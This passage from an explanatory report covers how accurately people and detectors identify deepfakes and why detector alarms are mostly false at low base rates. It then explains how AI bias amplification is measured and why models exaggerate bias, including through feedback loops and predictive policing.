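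*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used scripts about bank fraud, taxes and prizes, which are closer to the content of a scam. Participants classified only 37.5% of the clips correctly, which is worse than guessing. However, the study had just 22 participants and 16 clips, which used two human speakers and two generic AI voices. Participants also knew they were judging voices, so the study does not show how people behave during a real call.

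Listeners might be better at detecting a cloned voice if they know the speaker. Most listeners in these experiments heard strangers, whereas a scammer who clones a daughter's voice has to fool her mother. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026), participants who heard a clone of someone they knew often recognised the person but remarked on differences from the real voice. However, they were calmly evaluating an animated character, and a mother may attribute the same differences to panic or a bad connection.

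### How accurate are detectors?

A detector looks for traces of generation in the media itself, so it can work on files without a watermark or provenance record. It gives each file a score, and its designer or deployer chooses a threshold above which the file counts as fake. The choice affects two kinds of error:

- The false positive rate is the share of real files that the detector flags as fake. Specificity is the share that it correctly passes.
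- The false negative rate is the share of fakes that it misses. Sensitivity is the share that it catches.

Raising a detector's threshold reduces false positives but lets more fakes through. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold for each, researchers often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false positive and false negative rates are the same. A detector with an equal error rate of 5% can catch 95% of fakes while wrongly flagging 5% of real recordings.

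Detectors easily beat people on familiar material. The detector Müller and Choong ran alongside their game was right 94.5% of the time, but its accuracy fell to about 84% on speech from systems that work like language models. Some video detectors score 99.6% on FaceForensics++, an older laboratory collection of manipulated faces, but *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (2026) reports that they did much worse on a new collection that includes deepfakes circulating online.

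The newest figures for images are poor. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) compares three kinds of system on pictures from outside the laboratory. The table gives the average balanced accuracy for each kind. Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing would score 50%.

| System | AI images caught | Real photographs flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models that accept images | 51.9% | 5.6% | 73.1% |
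| Models specialised for forensic work | 38.7% | 17.8% | 60.4% |
| Dedicated image detectors | 27.6% | 11.6% | 58.0% |

The ten dedicated detectors missed almost three quarters of the AI images. The share of fakes each one caught was 21 to 70 percentage points lower than its own average on eight other benchmarks, where one detector had averaged 95% balanced accuracy. The new benchmark seems to favour difficult forgeries, so a detector might do better on everyday pictures, but people most need help with difficult forgeries.

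Earlier evidence covers more kinds of media. Deepfake-Eval-2024 is a collection of deepfakes that people shared on social media in 2024. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), no commercial detector reached 90% accuracy on this collection, and open-source detectors lost roughly half of their AUC. The AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random real file. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, so one that starts near 1 and loses half ends up near 0.5, which is about as good as guessing.

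These failures occur partly because a detector can learn shortcuts. If all the fakes in its training data came from a few generators, or were saved in a different format from the real files, it can score well by recognising those generators or that format. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes much of the field's apparent progress to such shortcuts. New generators leave traces that were not in the detector's training data, and resizing and recompression on social media can erase the traces it learned to detect.

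*Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a competition entry that scored perfectly in three of four categories but flagged as fake 11.25% of a set of real recordings its designers had not seen. The designers suspect a rule they had added about the files' sample rate, the number of measurements per second in a digital recording. Sample rate has nothing to do with whether a person is speaking. An average error rate can also hide higher rates for some groups of speakers.

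### Why most alarms would be false

Even a detector that kept its laboratory accuracy would have trouble with phone calls, because nearly all of them are genuine. Suppose that a phone company screens 100,000 calls, that 1 in 1,000 is fake, and that its detector has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Of the 100 fake calls, it catches 95. Of the 99,900 real calls, it wrongly flags 5%, or 4,995. The company gets 5,090 alarms, and the share that are right is

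95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9%

More than 98% of the alarms would be set off by genuine callers. People often expect 95% of alarms to be fake calls because they confuse the chance that a fake call sets off an alarm with the chance that an alarm was set off by a fake call. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy because it ignores the base rate, which here is the share of all calls that are fake. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) traces the argument in computer security to a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson, who applied it to software that watches networks for intruders.

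Even if the phone company's detector caught every fake, its alarms would still be right only 2% of the time, because catching more fakes doesn't reduce the number of false alarms on real calls. Raising specificity helps much more. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) considers a defence that stops 90% of attacks when 1 interaction in 1,000 is an attack. If the defence lets 99% of harmless interactions through, 8.3% of its interventions are justified. If it lets 99.9% through, 47.4% are.

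Commercial audio detectors fall far short of that standard. The error rates in the next table come from *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), which promotes a competing product, so they warrant some caution. The last column applies them to the example of 1 fake call in 1,000.

| Detector | Real speech flagged | Fakes missed | Alarms that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
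| Corsound AI | 1.0% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| Hive | 2.4% | 30.5% | 2.8% |
| NII Synthetiq | 6.6% | 14.2% | 1.3% |
| DetectifAI | 8.4% | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| Reality Defender | 53.7% | 3.6% | 0.2% |

These rates reflect each product's default threshold, which a customer might be able to change. Corsound AI's alarms would be the most reliable of the five, but the product misses nearly a quarter of the fakes. Reality Defender misses few fakes but flags more than half of all real speech as fake.

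The rarity of fakes is a problem for human listeners too. In Barrington's study, listeners mistook about a third of real clips for fakes. If 1 phone call in 1,000 were fake, someone with the same error rates would wrongly suspect more than 500 real calls for every fake they caught. Trusting callers by default is therefore reasonable, even though scammers exploit it.

A false alarm does less harm when the response to it is only a minor inconvenience. In the phone company's case, an alarm raises the chance that a call is fake from 0.1% to 1.9%. That is far too low to justify cutting off the caller, but it could justify ringing back on a known number before sending a large sum. Checking only such high-stakes requests may also raise the share of checked requests that are fake, since fraudsters concentrate on them. If 1 request in 100 were fake, 47.6% of interventions by the defence that lets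 99% of harmless interactions through would be correct, instead of 8.3%. Nobody knows the true rate of fakes for most kinds of call, so before relying on a detector, a deployer should calculate what share of its alarms would be false at a range of plausible rates.

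## How is bias amplification measured?

Researchers measure bias amplification by calculating how strongly a trait such as sex is associated with a label such as "cooking" in a model's output, then subtracting the strength of the same association in a baseline. Since 2017 they have found better ways to measure this association. Choosing the baseline is harder, because the choice depends on the research question.

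### Counting who appears with what

The first widely used metric comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*. They studied models that look at a photograph and predict both what is in it and whether the person is a man or a woman. For each activity, they calculated the share of images that showed one sex:

*b* = images of women doing it / images of women or men doing it

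They calculated *b* once from the human labels in the training data and once from the model's predictions for new photographs. The amplification is the difference:

amplification = *b*(predictions) − *b*(training data)

In their cooking example, women were 66% of the cooks in the training data and 84% in the predictions, so the amplification was 0.18. For an overall score, they took the sex with more than half of each activity's training images, calculated how much its share changed in the predictions, and averaged the changes. The average was 0.050 for activities in imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled by activity, and 0.036 for objects in COCO, a collection labelled by object. Amplification was greater for activities where one sex had more than 70% of the training images, averaging 0.072.

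This metric is convenient because nobody has to label the new photographs by hand. But *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) showed that it can give badly misleading results.

One problem is that the measure tracks only the majority sex. Suppose that 40 of 50 women and 10 of 50 men in a set of photos are painting. One model wrongly labels the 10 men who are painting as not painting, and another wrongly labels the 10 women who aren't painting as painting. Each makes ten mistakes in the direction of the stereotype, but the first scores 0.20 and the second only 0.03.

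The 2017 metric also does not distinguish between a group that is common in the data and a group that is linked to the task. Men appear in about 71% of the COCO photographs but only 56% of those with an oven, so women appear with ovens more often than chance would predict. Because 56% is more than half, the metric still classes ovens as male. The model exaggerated the link between women and ovens, but its score was −0.10, which wrongly indicates that it reduced the bias.

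Finally, the metric cannot show which prediction was wrong. Men's share of the keyboard images rose from 70% in the training data to 83% in the predictions. The model might have added keyboards to pictures of men, or labelled people near keyboards as men. Wang and Russakovsky compared the predictions with the correct labels and found that the error was in predicting sex. The model labelled 78% of the people in keyboard photographs as men when the correct share was 70%, but it predicted keyboards too rarely in photographs of men.

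The model predicted "man" for 75.6% of images, when the true figure was 71.2%. Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the cut-off for that prediction until the overall share was correct, and the amplification score fell from 0.040 to 0.001. In COCO, the metric therefore seems to have measured mostly this general overprediction of "man" rather than stronger links between men and particular objects.

### Separating the two directions

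Wang and Russakovsky's own metric gives two scores. The attribute-to-task score measures how far a person's protected attribute sways the prediction of an activity or object, and the task-to-attribute score measures the reverse. For the attribute-to-task score, they take each group *a* and task *t* and calculate

Δ = P(model predicts *t* | group is *a*) − P(*t* is true | group is *a*)

The vertical bar means "given that". The score is the average of *s* × Δ over all pairs of group and task. The sign *s* is +1 if the group and the task occur together in the training data more often than they would by chance (P(*a* and *t*) > P(*a*) × P(*t*)), and −1 otherwise. For the task-to-attribute score, *a* and *t* swap places in Δ.

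Suppose that "nurse" is true of 30% of women and 10% of men in the data, and that a model predicts it for 40% of women and 5% of men. Nursing goes with being a woman, so *s* is +1 for women, whose Δ is 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10. For men *s* is −1 and Δ is 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05, which contributes +0.05. The attribute-to-task amplification is

(0.10 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.075

On average, then, the model moved each group 7.5 percentage points further in the direction it already leaned.

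Unlike the 2017 metric, this score doesn't change with the number of men and women in the data. With 100 women and 100 men, women's share of the nurses rises from 75% in the data (30 of 40) to 89% in the model's predictions (40 of 45), and the older metric gives 0.14. With 100 women and 900 men, the data has 30 female and 90 male nurses, so the older metric classes nursing as a male job. The model predicts 40 female and 45 male nurses, so men's share falls from 75% to 53% and the metric gives −0.22. The model labels the same proportion of each gender as nurses in both cases, but the older metric shows amplification in the first and a large reduction in the second.

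Wang and Russakovsky tested their metric by masking the people in COCO photographs. When a person is hidden, their sex has less chance to affect which objects the model predicts, but the model has to rely more on the objects to predict the person's sex. As expected, the attribute-to-task score fell from 0.001 to −0.005, and the task-to-attribute score rose from 0.027 to 0.049. The 2017 metric rose from 0.010 to 0.019, so by that metric alone, masking would have appeared only to increase bias.

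Bias amplification scores are small and vary by chance. Retraining a model from a different random start can noticeably shift its amplification score while leaving its accuracy almost unchanged. Wang and Russakovsky therefore recommend reporting a margin of error, which 25 of the 48 recent fairness papers they checked did not do.

Researchers still use the directional approach. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) adapts it to software that marks the work of students learning English. The paper takes the gap between these students and other students in the software's marks, then subtracts the corresponding gap in the labelled data.

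### Guessing one label from the other

The 2017 and 2021 metrics, which rely on counting, can miss bias amplification when the training data is balanced. If half of the people cooking in the training images are women, these metrics detect no link between gender and cooking that a model could amplify. But a model can still learn such a link from things in the images that nobody labelled. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of children, who might appear in many cooking pictures and more often with women than with men.

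They proposed measuring "leakage" instead. They trained a second model, which they call an attacker, to guess a person's sex from nothing but the list of objects in the picture. The share of correct guesses from the true labels is the dataset leakage, λ_D, and the share from the first model's outputs is the model leakage, λ_M:

amplification = λ_M − λ_D

A model's errors scramble its outputs, which would make comparing them with the true labels unfair, so the researchers randomly corrupted the labels until they were as inaccurate as the model's outputs. In a version of COCO balanced by sex for each object, the attacker guessed correctly 53% of the time from the corrupted labels and 63% of the time from the model's outputs. This 10-point amplification was about the same as in the unbalanced data. Some of it may come from the set-up, because the attacker received finely graded scores from the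 model, which carry more information than the yes-or-no labels it received from the data.

Leakage does not separate the two directions. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, combined the two ideas in a metric called Directional Predictability Amplification. To measure the attribute-to-task direction, they give one attacker each person's true sex and have it guess the true task. They give another attacker the same information and have it guess the task that the model predicted. If Ψ_D is the first attacker's success and Ψ_M the second's, then

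DPA = (Ψ_M − Ψ_D) / (Ψ_M + Ψ_D)

The score ranges from −1 to 1, and a positive score means amplification. In the other direction, the attackers receive the true task and guess the true or the predicted sex.

Dividing by the sum gives more weight to a new bias than to an equal increase in an existing one. An increase from 0 to 0.05 gives a DPA of 1, while an increase from 0.90 to 0.95 gives 0.03. Tokas and colleagues argue that introducing bias into unbiased data is more worrying than slightly worsening an existing bias. However, the difference in DPA depends on how the attacker's success is measured. With plain accuracy, an attacker that chooses at random between two equally common answers scores 0.50, and an increase to 0.55 gives a DPA of only 0.05.

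DPA's designers tested nine image models on a balanced version of imSitu. Every model scored zero on the 2017 and 2021 metrics, but DPA ranked the models in the same order as a separate estimate of how strongly sex influenced their predictions. This agreement is encouraging, although the estimate is indirect and DPA's designers chose it.

DPA also defines unbiased data differently. Suppose that 200 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and an employer hires 50 of the men and 25 of the women. This data is unbiased under the 2021 metric because the hiring rate is 25% for both sexes, but biased under DPA because the four combinations of sex and outcome are not equally common. Tokas and colleagues accept that the 2021 metric suits hiring better. The table compares the four metrics.

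| Metric | Works on balanced data | Separates directions | Gives a score for each pair of group and task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2017 | No | No | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues, 2018 | Yes | No | No |
| Wang and Russakovsky, 2021 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tokas and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | Yes | No |

The last column matters to anyone trying to fix a model. If a model exaggerates the link between women and cooking but weakens the link between men and gardening, DPA gives only the net effect.

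Newer work extends these methods to sentences. "He has a ball" and "He does not have a ball" contain the same labels, so a metric that uses only labels scores them the same. In *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025) compare captions written by people with captions written by a model. They delete the words that reveal a person's sex and train an attacker model to guess it from the rest. In one test they balanced men and women for each object but not for each verb, so that men were more often "laying" on a bed and women more often "sitting" on one. The label-only metrics showed no bias in these captions, while the new measure rose from 0.64 to 0.89 as they increased the verb imbalance. To get a usable formula, they had to replace the probability of a whole sentence with the frequency of its object word, which they warn can push the score up or down.

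### Choosing a baseline

The usual baselines for measuring bias amplification can differ widely, as they do for engineers. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) found that women were 25% of the engineers in pictures used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Women are 16% of engineers in the American workforce, according to official statistics in *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026). A generator that drew 16% of its engineers as women would amplify bias relative to the training pictures, show no amplification relative to the workforce, and fall 34 percentage points short of equal shares.

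Wang and Russakovsky found the same problem in a real system. They had FitBERT, a language model that fills in blanks, choose pronouns for people in various occupations. The task-to-attribute score was 0.137 when they compared its choices with equal shares of "he" and "she", 0.037 when they used the pronouns in English Wikipedia, part of the model's training data, and −0.125 when they used American labour statistics. The negative score meant that the same choices counted as a reduction in bias, even though the model favoured "he" overall.

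Even a researcher who has settled on the training data has to decide which part of it to use. Seshadri and colleagues had Stable Diffusion draw people in 62 occupations from short prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They compared the percentage of women in the results, *G*, with the percentage in training pictures whose captions named the same occupation, *T*:

amplification = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

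Women were 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% of those in the generated ones, so the amplification for engineers was 15 points. But people writing captions tend to mention a person's sex when it is unexpected. Captions gave the sex of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. The prompts never mentioned sex, so the fairer comparison is with training pictures whose captions don't mention it either. Women were only 10% of the engineers in those pictures, the same share as in the generated ones, so the amplification disappeared.

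The researchers then matched captions and prompts more and more closely. The table gives the average amplification across occupations for version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion.

| Comparison | Amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that do not mention sex | 8.66 |
| Only the captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions together | 4.35 |
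| Captions reused word for word as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure understates the model's amplification because many of the reused captions said "man" or "woman", so the model only had to follow the instruction. For reused captions that did not mention sex, the amplification was 2.05 points, which is still small. Most of the original 12.57 points therefore came from comparing dissimilar texts, though the 4.35 points left after both restrictions may include some real amplification.

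This makes no practical difference to someone who types "engineer" and gets nine men out of ten. The matched comparison helps to explain where the imbalance comes from, while a comparison with the workforce shows how far the pictures are from reality. Gupta and Brown compared pictures with the workforce for 20 occupations, using Stable Diffusion 1.5, a slightly later version of the same generator. It drew men 77% of the time, and women's share of the pictures was on average 27.1 percentage points below their share of the American workforce. The two studies used different occupations and prompts, but a model can clearly stay close to its training data and still be far from the real workforce.

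Labour statistics are an imperfect baseline because they vary with how a job is defined and which region they cover. "Cleaner" could mean a janitor (about 29% women in the United States) or a housekeeper (about 89%), and Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46%. The generators drew a smaller share of women than either figure, but a milder bias could change direction depending on the definition. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) scored Google's Imagen 4 Fast at +0.60% against American data, a slight amplification, and −2.00% against global data, a slight reduction. With 25 images for each job category, one extra picture of a man would have moved the score by about six points, so neither result differs meaningfully from zero.

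Equal shares avoid these problems of definition, but checking only the total can be misleading. In the same tests, Runway's Gen-4 drew men in 46.7% of its pictures overall. It still had the highest amplification score of the 13 generators, because it drew men in 96% of the pictures of stereotypically male jobs and 4% of those of stereotypically female jobs.

### What the scores leave out

Every metric, including the attacker methods, requires a person or software to first label people by the protected attribute. These studies mostly sort people into men and women by appearance, so their results do not cover non-binary people. The attacker methods can detect the effect of an unlabelled object, such as a child in the kitchen, but cannot identify the object.

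A model can also amplify bias in combinations of traits, even when each trait looks fine alone. In the imSitu image dataset, pictures of people unloading things lean male, and so do pictures taken indoors, but pictures of people unloading things indoors lean female because they often show laundry or dishes. *Men Also Do Laundry* (Zhao, Andrews and Xiang, 2022) proposed a metric that covers such combinations and averages the size of each change, ignoring its sign. Otherwise, increases and decreases can cancel out, as changes of +0.61 and −0.60 nearly did in one of the paper's tests. However, the average no longer shows whether bias rose or fell.

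Rare combinations are also hard to measure, because a handful of pictures can swing the result. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) suggests leaving out the rarest combinations or giving more weight to common ones. Both make the score steadier, but they count the smallest groups least or not at all, and those groups may most need checking.

These scores count a model's errors but don't measure the harm those errors do to people, so wrongly labelling a woman as cooking can count as much as wrongly labelling a man as holding a tennis racket. A model that makes no errors has no amplification, even if its training data reflects unfairness in the world.

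Wang and Russakovsky illustrate this with COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether people accused of crimes in the United States will reoffend. Its bias amplification was close to zero at almost every cut-off for "high risk". But among people who did not reoffend, the share it had wrongly classed as high risk differed greatly between two racial groups. The tool had learned from arrest records, which reflect whom the police chose to arrest as well as who committed crimes, so it could reproduce any bias in those records without amplifying it.

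## Why do models exaggerate the bias in their data?

Models exaggerate bias largely because the likeliest answer is often the stereotypical one, and a model that always gives it leaves out the exceptions. The effect can grow, shrink or reverse depending on how easily a model recognises someone's group and on the settings that control its output. Feedback loops can pass the exaggeration to the next model. Almost all the evidence for these explanations comes from proofs and laboratory experiments rather than systems in everyday use.

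### Picking the likeliest answer

Suppose that a model has to label photographs of hospital staff as "nurse" or "doctor". Nurses make up 53% of the people shown, and nothing in the pictures helps to tell the two jobs apart. If the model answers "nurse" for a fraction *q* of the pictures, the share it gets right is

accuracy = 0.53*q* + 0.47(1 − *q*) = 0.47 + 0.06*q*

Accuracy rises with *q*, so the most accurate model sets *q* to 1 and calls everyone a nurse. It is right 53% of the time, but nurses go from 53% of the data to 100% of its answers. A model that samples in proportion to the data sets *q* to 0.53. It is right 50.2% of the time, and nurses stay at 53% of its answers. In this example, the first model is less than 3 points more accurate than the second, but it amplifies the majority by 47 points. Choosing the more common answer may also help explain an experiment in which a network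 trained on people's slightly biased judgements at least tripled their bias.

Informative features weaken the effect. If 90% of the pictures include a readable name badge, the model has to guess only for the other 10%. It guesses "nurse" for all of those, so nurses make up 57.7% of its answers (0.9 × 53% + 0.1 × 100%). Even an unreliable clue can remove the exaggeration. When a clue that is right 60% of the time suggests "doctor", the chance that the person is a doctor rises from 47% to 57%, so the most accurate model follows the clue. It then labels 50.6% of the people as nurses, slightly fewer than in the data. But if 90% of the staff were nurses, the same clue would raise the chance of "doctor" only to 14%, and the model would still label everyone a nurse.

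The arithmetic is certain, but not all real systems follow the rule. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) compares two ways of generating text with GPT-2, a small language model. Beam search looks for the most likely continuation, while nucleus sampling draws words at random from the more probable ones. Beam search averaged 2.5 quotation marks per text, compared with 0.4 for nucleus sampling. In this test, more quotation marks were a sign of repetitive writing.

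Some image classifiers also avoid exaggerating bias, even though they always pick the most likely label. If a network has fitted its training images almost perfectly, including the unusual ones, it tends to label hard cases in roughly the same proportions as the data. Experiments support this conjecture, but researchers have not established it for language models.

### When the group is easier to see than the answer

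A model can also exaggerate bias by using a person's group as a shortcut. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) ran the first controlled study of when this happens, in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*. They divided small pictures of clothes, animals and objects into two arbitrary classes, then inverted some of the pictures, so that the inverted and unaltered pictures formed two artificial groups. By choosing which pictures to invert, they controlled how strongly group and class were correlated. They trained networks to predict the class and measured amplification with Wang and Russakovsky's attribute-to-task score.

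Amplification depended heavily on whether the group was easier to recognise than the class. In one test, researchers blended a photograph showing the class with one showing the group. The networks reduced the bias when the group photograph was faint and amplified it when that photograph was clearly more visible than the other. Something similar may happen with pictures of people if a person's apparent sex is easier to recognise than what the person is doing.

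The same idea explains why amplification changed during training. It was strongest early on, when the networks had learned to recognise the group but not the class, which was harder, and it mostly declined as they learned the class. When Hall and colleagues made the class easier to recognise than the group, the networks instead reduced bias early in training.

Other design choices had less straightforward effects:

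- **Bias in the data.** Amplification generally grew with the bias in the training data. It was absent when the data had no bias, and it disappeared when group and class matched perfectly, because there was nothing left to exaggerate.
- **Size of the network.** The smallest and the largest networks both amplified more than those in between. The researchers suspect that small networks can extract only the easy signal, while large ones use both signals to make their predictions more confident.
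- **Amount of data.** Amplification was greatest with a moderate number of training pictures. More pictures helped the networks to learn the class properly, and with very few they probably never learned the bias at all.

A designer who tunes a model only for accuracy may therefore miss the setting with the least amplification. In these tests, the complexity penalty that minimised amplification was nearly three times as strong as the one that gave the best accuracy. However, the groups were artificial, there were only two classes, and several of the explanations are informed guesses. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) has since added theorems that predict when models will amplify bias or reduce it, and experiments that support those theorems.

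### Settings in a finished model

Hall and colleagues varied how they built and trained their networks. Later work on image generators showed that amplification can also depend on settings chosen after training, such as the number of noise-removing steps a diffusion model takes. *How I Met Your Bias* reports that changing these settings alone can make the same trained model reduce bias or amplify it.

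One of the settings is guidance, which controls how closely a picture follows its prompt. At each step the model makes one prediction with the prompt, *P*, and another without it, *U*, then exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = *P* + *w*(*P* − *U*)

A larger guidance weight *w* usually gives sharper but less varied pictures, closer to the average example of whatever the prompt names. If most examples share a trait, the average one has it too. In tests on handwritten digits with colour-coded backgrounds, the link between digit and colour was weaker than in the training data at low guidance and stronger at high guidance.

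The bias also tended to grow with the number of steps. When the researchers asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "A portrait photo of a lawyer" using between 6 and 250 steps, the share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%, so the share of women ranged from about 1 in 20 to 1 in 77. Picture quality stopped improving early, but the share of men kept rising. The researchers suspect that the calculation is less accurate with few steps, and that the errors shift some pictures towards rarer results.

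The lawyer test shows that bias changed, but not that the model amplified the bias in its training data, because the researchers didn't estimate how many of the lawyers in that data were men. They also relied on another AI model to judge each person's sex. Extra steps don't always have this effect either, since changing the number of steps in an older sampling method did not amplify the bias in a collection of faces. But Stable Diffusion is publicly released, so its users could produce the shift seen in the lawyer test without knowing it.

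### Training on other models' output

The exaggeration can build up when one model's output becomes another's training data. In Taori and Hashimoto's example, people post photographs online with tags generated by software, and a designer collects them to train the software's next version. They proved that there is a limit to how much this loop can exaggerate the bias.

Suppose that in every round the previous model supplies 80% of the new labels and people supply 20%. Let δ be the most bias that a model can add to whatever is in its training data. If the model's excess bias over the original human labels settles at *E*, the training data carries an excess of 0.8*E* and the model adds at most δ. The largest possible value is therefore

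*E* = 0.8*E* + δ, which gives *E* = 5δ

In general, the limit is δ divided by the share of new labels that come from people. If people supply a fifth of the new labels, a model that adds 1 point of bias can't end up more than 5 points above the original, however many rounds follow. The proof assumes that the mix of pictures stays the same and that δ does not grow as the dataset does.

The limit is reassuring only when δ is small. In one experiment, half of the pictures showed dogs, and the first model reproduced that share closely. With 80% of new labels coming from models, the share of "dog" labels rose by only 0.8% over 90 rounds, while overall accuracy improved. Another experiment used imSitu activities whose images were mostly of women. Women were about 70% of the people in the data, 90% in the first model's labels and 97% after 16 rounds. The first model added 20 points before there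 was any loop, and the loop added 7 more. In activities whose images were mostly of men, the share of men also rose.

The way a model chooses its answers also affects how much it exaggerates bias. After 13 rounds, texts produced by beam search averaged 5.7 quotation marks, up from 2.5, while those from nucleus sampling averaged 0.6, up from 0.4. With beam search, the first model's output was already less toxic than its data, and the loop made it even less toxic.

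Sampling in proportion doesn't remove the danger entirely, because small groups can vanish by chance. If a group makes up 1% of a model's output and the next model trains on 100 random examples of that output, there is a 37% chance that none of them includes the group. The next model would then have no examples of the group to learn from. Larger samples make this less likely in any one round, but losses can accumulate over many rounds.

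Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, trained chains of image generators, each on the pictures made by the one before. With celebrity faces grouped by sex, the smaller group eventually fell to 0% of the output. But the larger group didn't always displace the smaller one. Generators trained on coloured digits converged on shapes resembling an 8, with little change in the balance between groups, and a chain trained on a more varied set of faces lost quality but kept its groups balanced. Mixing in an equal amount of real data greatly slowed the decline.

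The experiment also showed how a designer could overlook the problem. Wyllie and colleagues trained chains of classifiers, each on labels produced by the one before it. When they checked each classifier against those labels, it appeared almost perfectly accurate and fair. When they checked against the original data, they found that accuracy had fallen and the gaps between groups had grown.

Language models can drift in the same way. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a small model on short biographies from 28 occupations, then had it write new biographies for further rounds of training. In some runs it continued the openings of real biographies, and in others it wrote whole ones after seeing three examples. The researchers measured the gap between the sexes in how often each model recognised a person's occupation. After the initial training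 on human text, the typical gap was 13.2 percentage points.

| Text used in later rounds | Model trained each round | Highest later gap | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | Same model | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Continued biographies | Same model | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Whole generated biographies | Same model | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Continued biographies | Fresh copy | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Whole generated biographies | Fresh copy | 19.7 | 18.9 |

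Some individual changes were much larger than the average. When the same model was trained repeatedly on continued biographies, its recognition rate for male nurses went from 9 points below its rate for female nurses to 43 points below. The gap in the third row fell back to 13.5, but probably not because the model had become fairer. Its score on a general knowledge test had dropped to 24.6%, about what random guessing would give, and it had become worse at recognising occupations.

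These experiments show that the loop can happen, but not that it has made any commercial model more biased. Most used small models and far more repetition than a designer would normally choose. Designers can also filter their data or keep plenty of human material in it. Still, Taori and Hashimoto note that Google researchers began watermarking their system's translations because they feared training on them later.

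Models can also pass bias to each other without any new training. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) repeatedly had one model draw a picture, another describe it in at most 60 words, and the first draw a new picture from the description. They started with real photographs or with prompts such as "a person feeling happy". The people in the pictures tended to become younger, and the pictures of people expressing emotions also tended to show more women. The drift towards women was much less apparent in pictures of activities.

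### Patrols that create their own records

A loop can run through the world as well, if a system's decisions determine what it can learn next. Predictive policing software uses crime records to decide where to send patrols, and the patrols then add to the records. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, represented this process with an urn, a standard device in probability theory. Imagine one officer and two areas, A and B:

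1. Fill an urn with red balls for crimes recorded in A and black balls for crimes recorded in B.
2. Each day, draw a ball at random, send the officer to the matching area, and put the ball back.
3. Let the officer find a crime there with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate.
4. If the officer finds one, add another ball of the same colour. Otherwise, leave the urn as it is.

If the two areas have equal crime rates, the officer should split the time evenly between them. Instead, the split settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls and the early draws. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final split is equally likely.

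A small difference in crime rates leads to a worse result. Suppose that the rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, so that B deserves 52.4% of the patrols. If B's share of the balls is *x*, its expected share of newly added balls is

0.11*x* / (0.11*x* + 0.10(1 − *x*))

This is larger than *x* as long as the urn contains both colours. When B has 50% of the balls, it gets 52.4% of the new ones, and when it has 90%, it gets 90.8%. B's share therefore tends to grow, and Ensign and colleagues proved that it approaches 100% in the long run. The software treats B's longer record as evidence of more crime, although much of that record exists only because the officer was there.

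Reports from residents weaken the loop because people can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. If reports and patrol discoveries count equally in the example, the researchers' formula gives B 53.6% of the patrols, close to the correct 52.4%. The error tends to grow when crime rates differ more or when patrol discoveries count for more. The error disappears if the system learns only from reports and those reports are accurate, or if it properly corrects for where the patrols went.

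The researchers also ran simulations with data from Oakland, California. Estimates of drug use justified sending 56.7% of patrols to one of two areas, but the urn model eventually sent every patrol there when it learned only from patrol discoveries. The predictions of PredPol, a commercial program that police forces had used, varied widely from one run to the next and did not settle on the correct share.

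These results come from a proof and simulations, not from observations of a police force. Real software might use more than crime counts, and commanders can overrule it. On the other hand, the model is built on the generous assumption that officers find crime, and residents report it, at the true rate everywhere. If people in some areas are less willing to call the police, the reports would add another bias.

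Ensign and colleagues expect similar loops in hiring and lending. An employer sees how well someone works only after hiring them, and a bank learns whether someone repays only after making the loan. If a model wrongly rejects most people from a group, the employer or bank gets little of the evidence that could correct the mistake.

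## Which AI systems in use amplify bias?

Image generators give the clearest evidence that commercial AI systems amplify bias. Many of them depict a higher share of men in male-dominated jobs than those jobs have in reality, and they widen a racial gap in the attractiveness scores that rating software gives faces. Hiring audits have less consistent results. One language model from 2023 favoured white applicants at least as much as American employers did, but newer models mostly show little bias or favour Black and female applicants. The best-known cases in medicine and policing show bias, but they don't show that software amplified it.

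### Hiring, from older models to newer ones

Most hiring audits use a method from labour economics. Researchers write résumés that differ only in the applicant's name, which suggests a race and a sex, and check whether the AI system responds to them the same way. A consistent difference is bias. To test for amplification, researchers can compare that difference with the one in employers' own responses to the same names.

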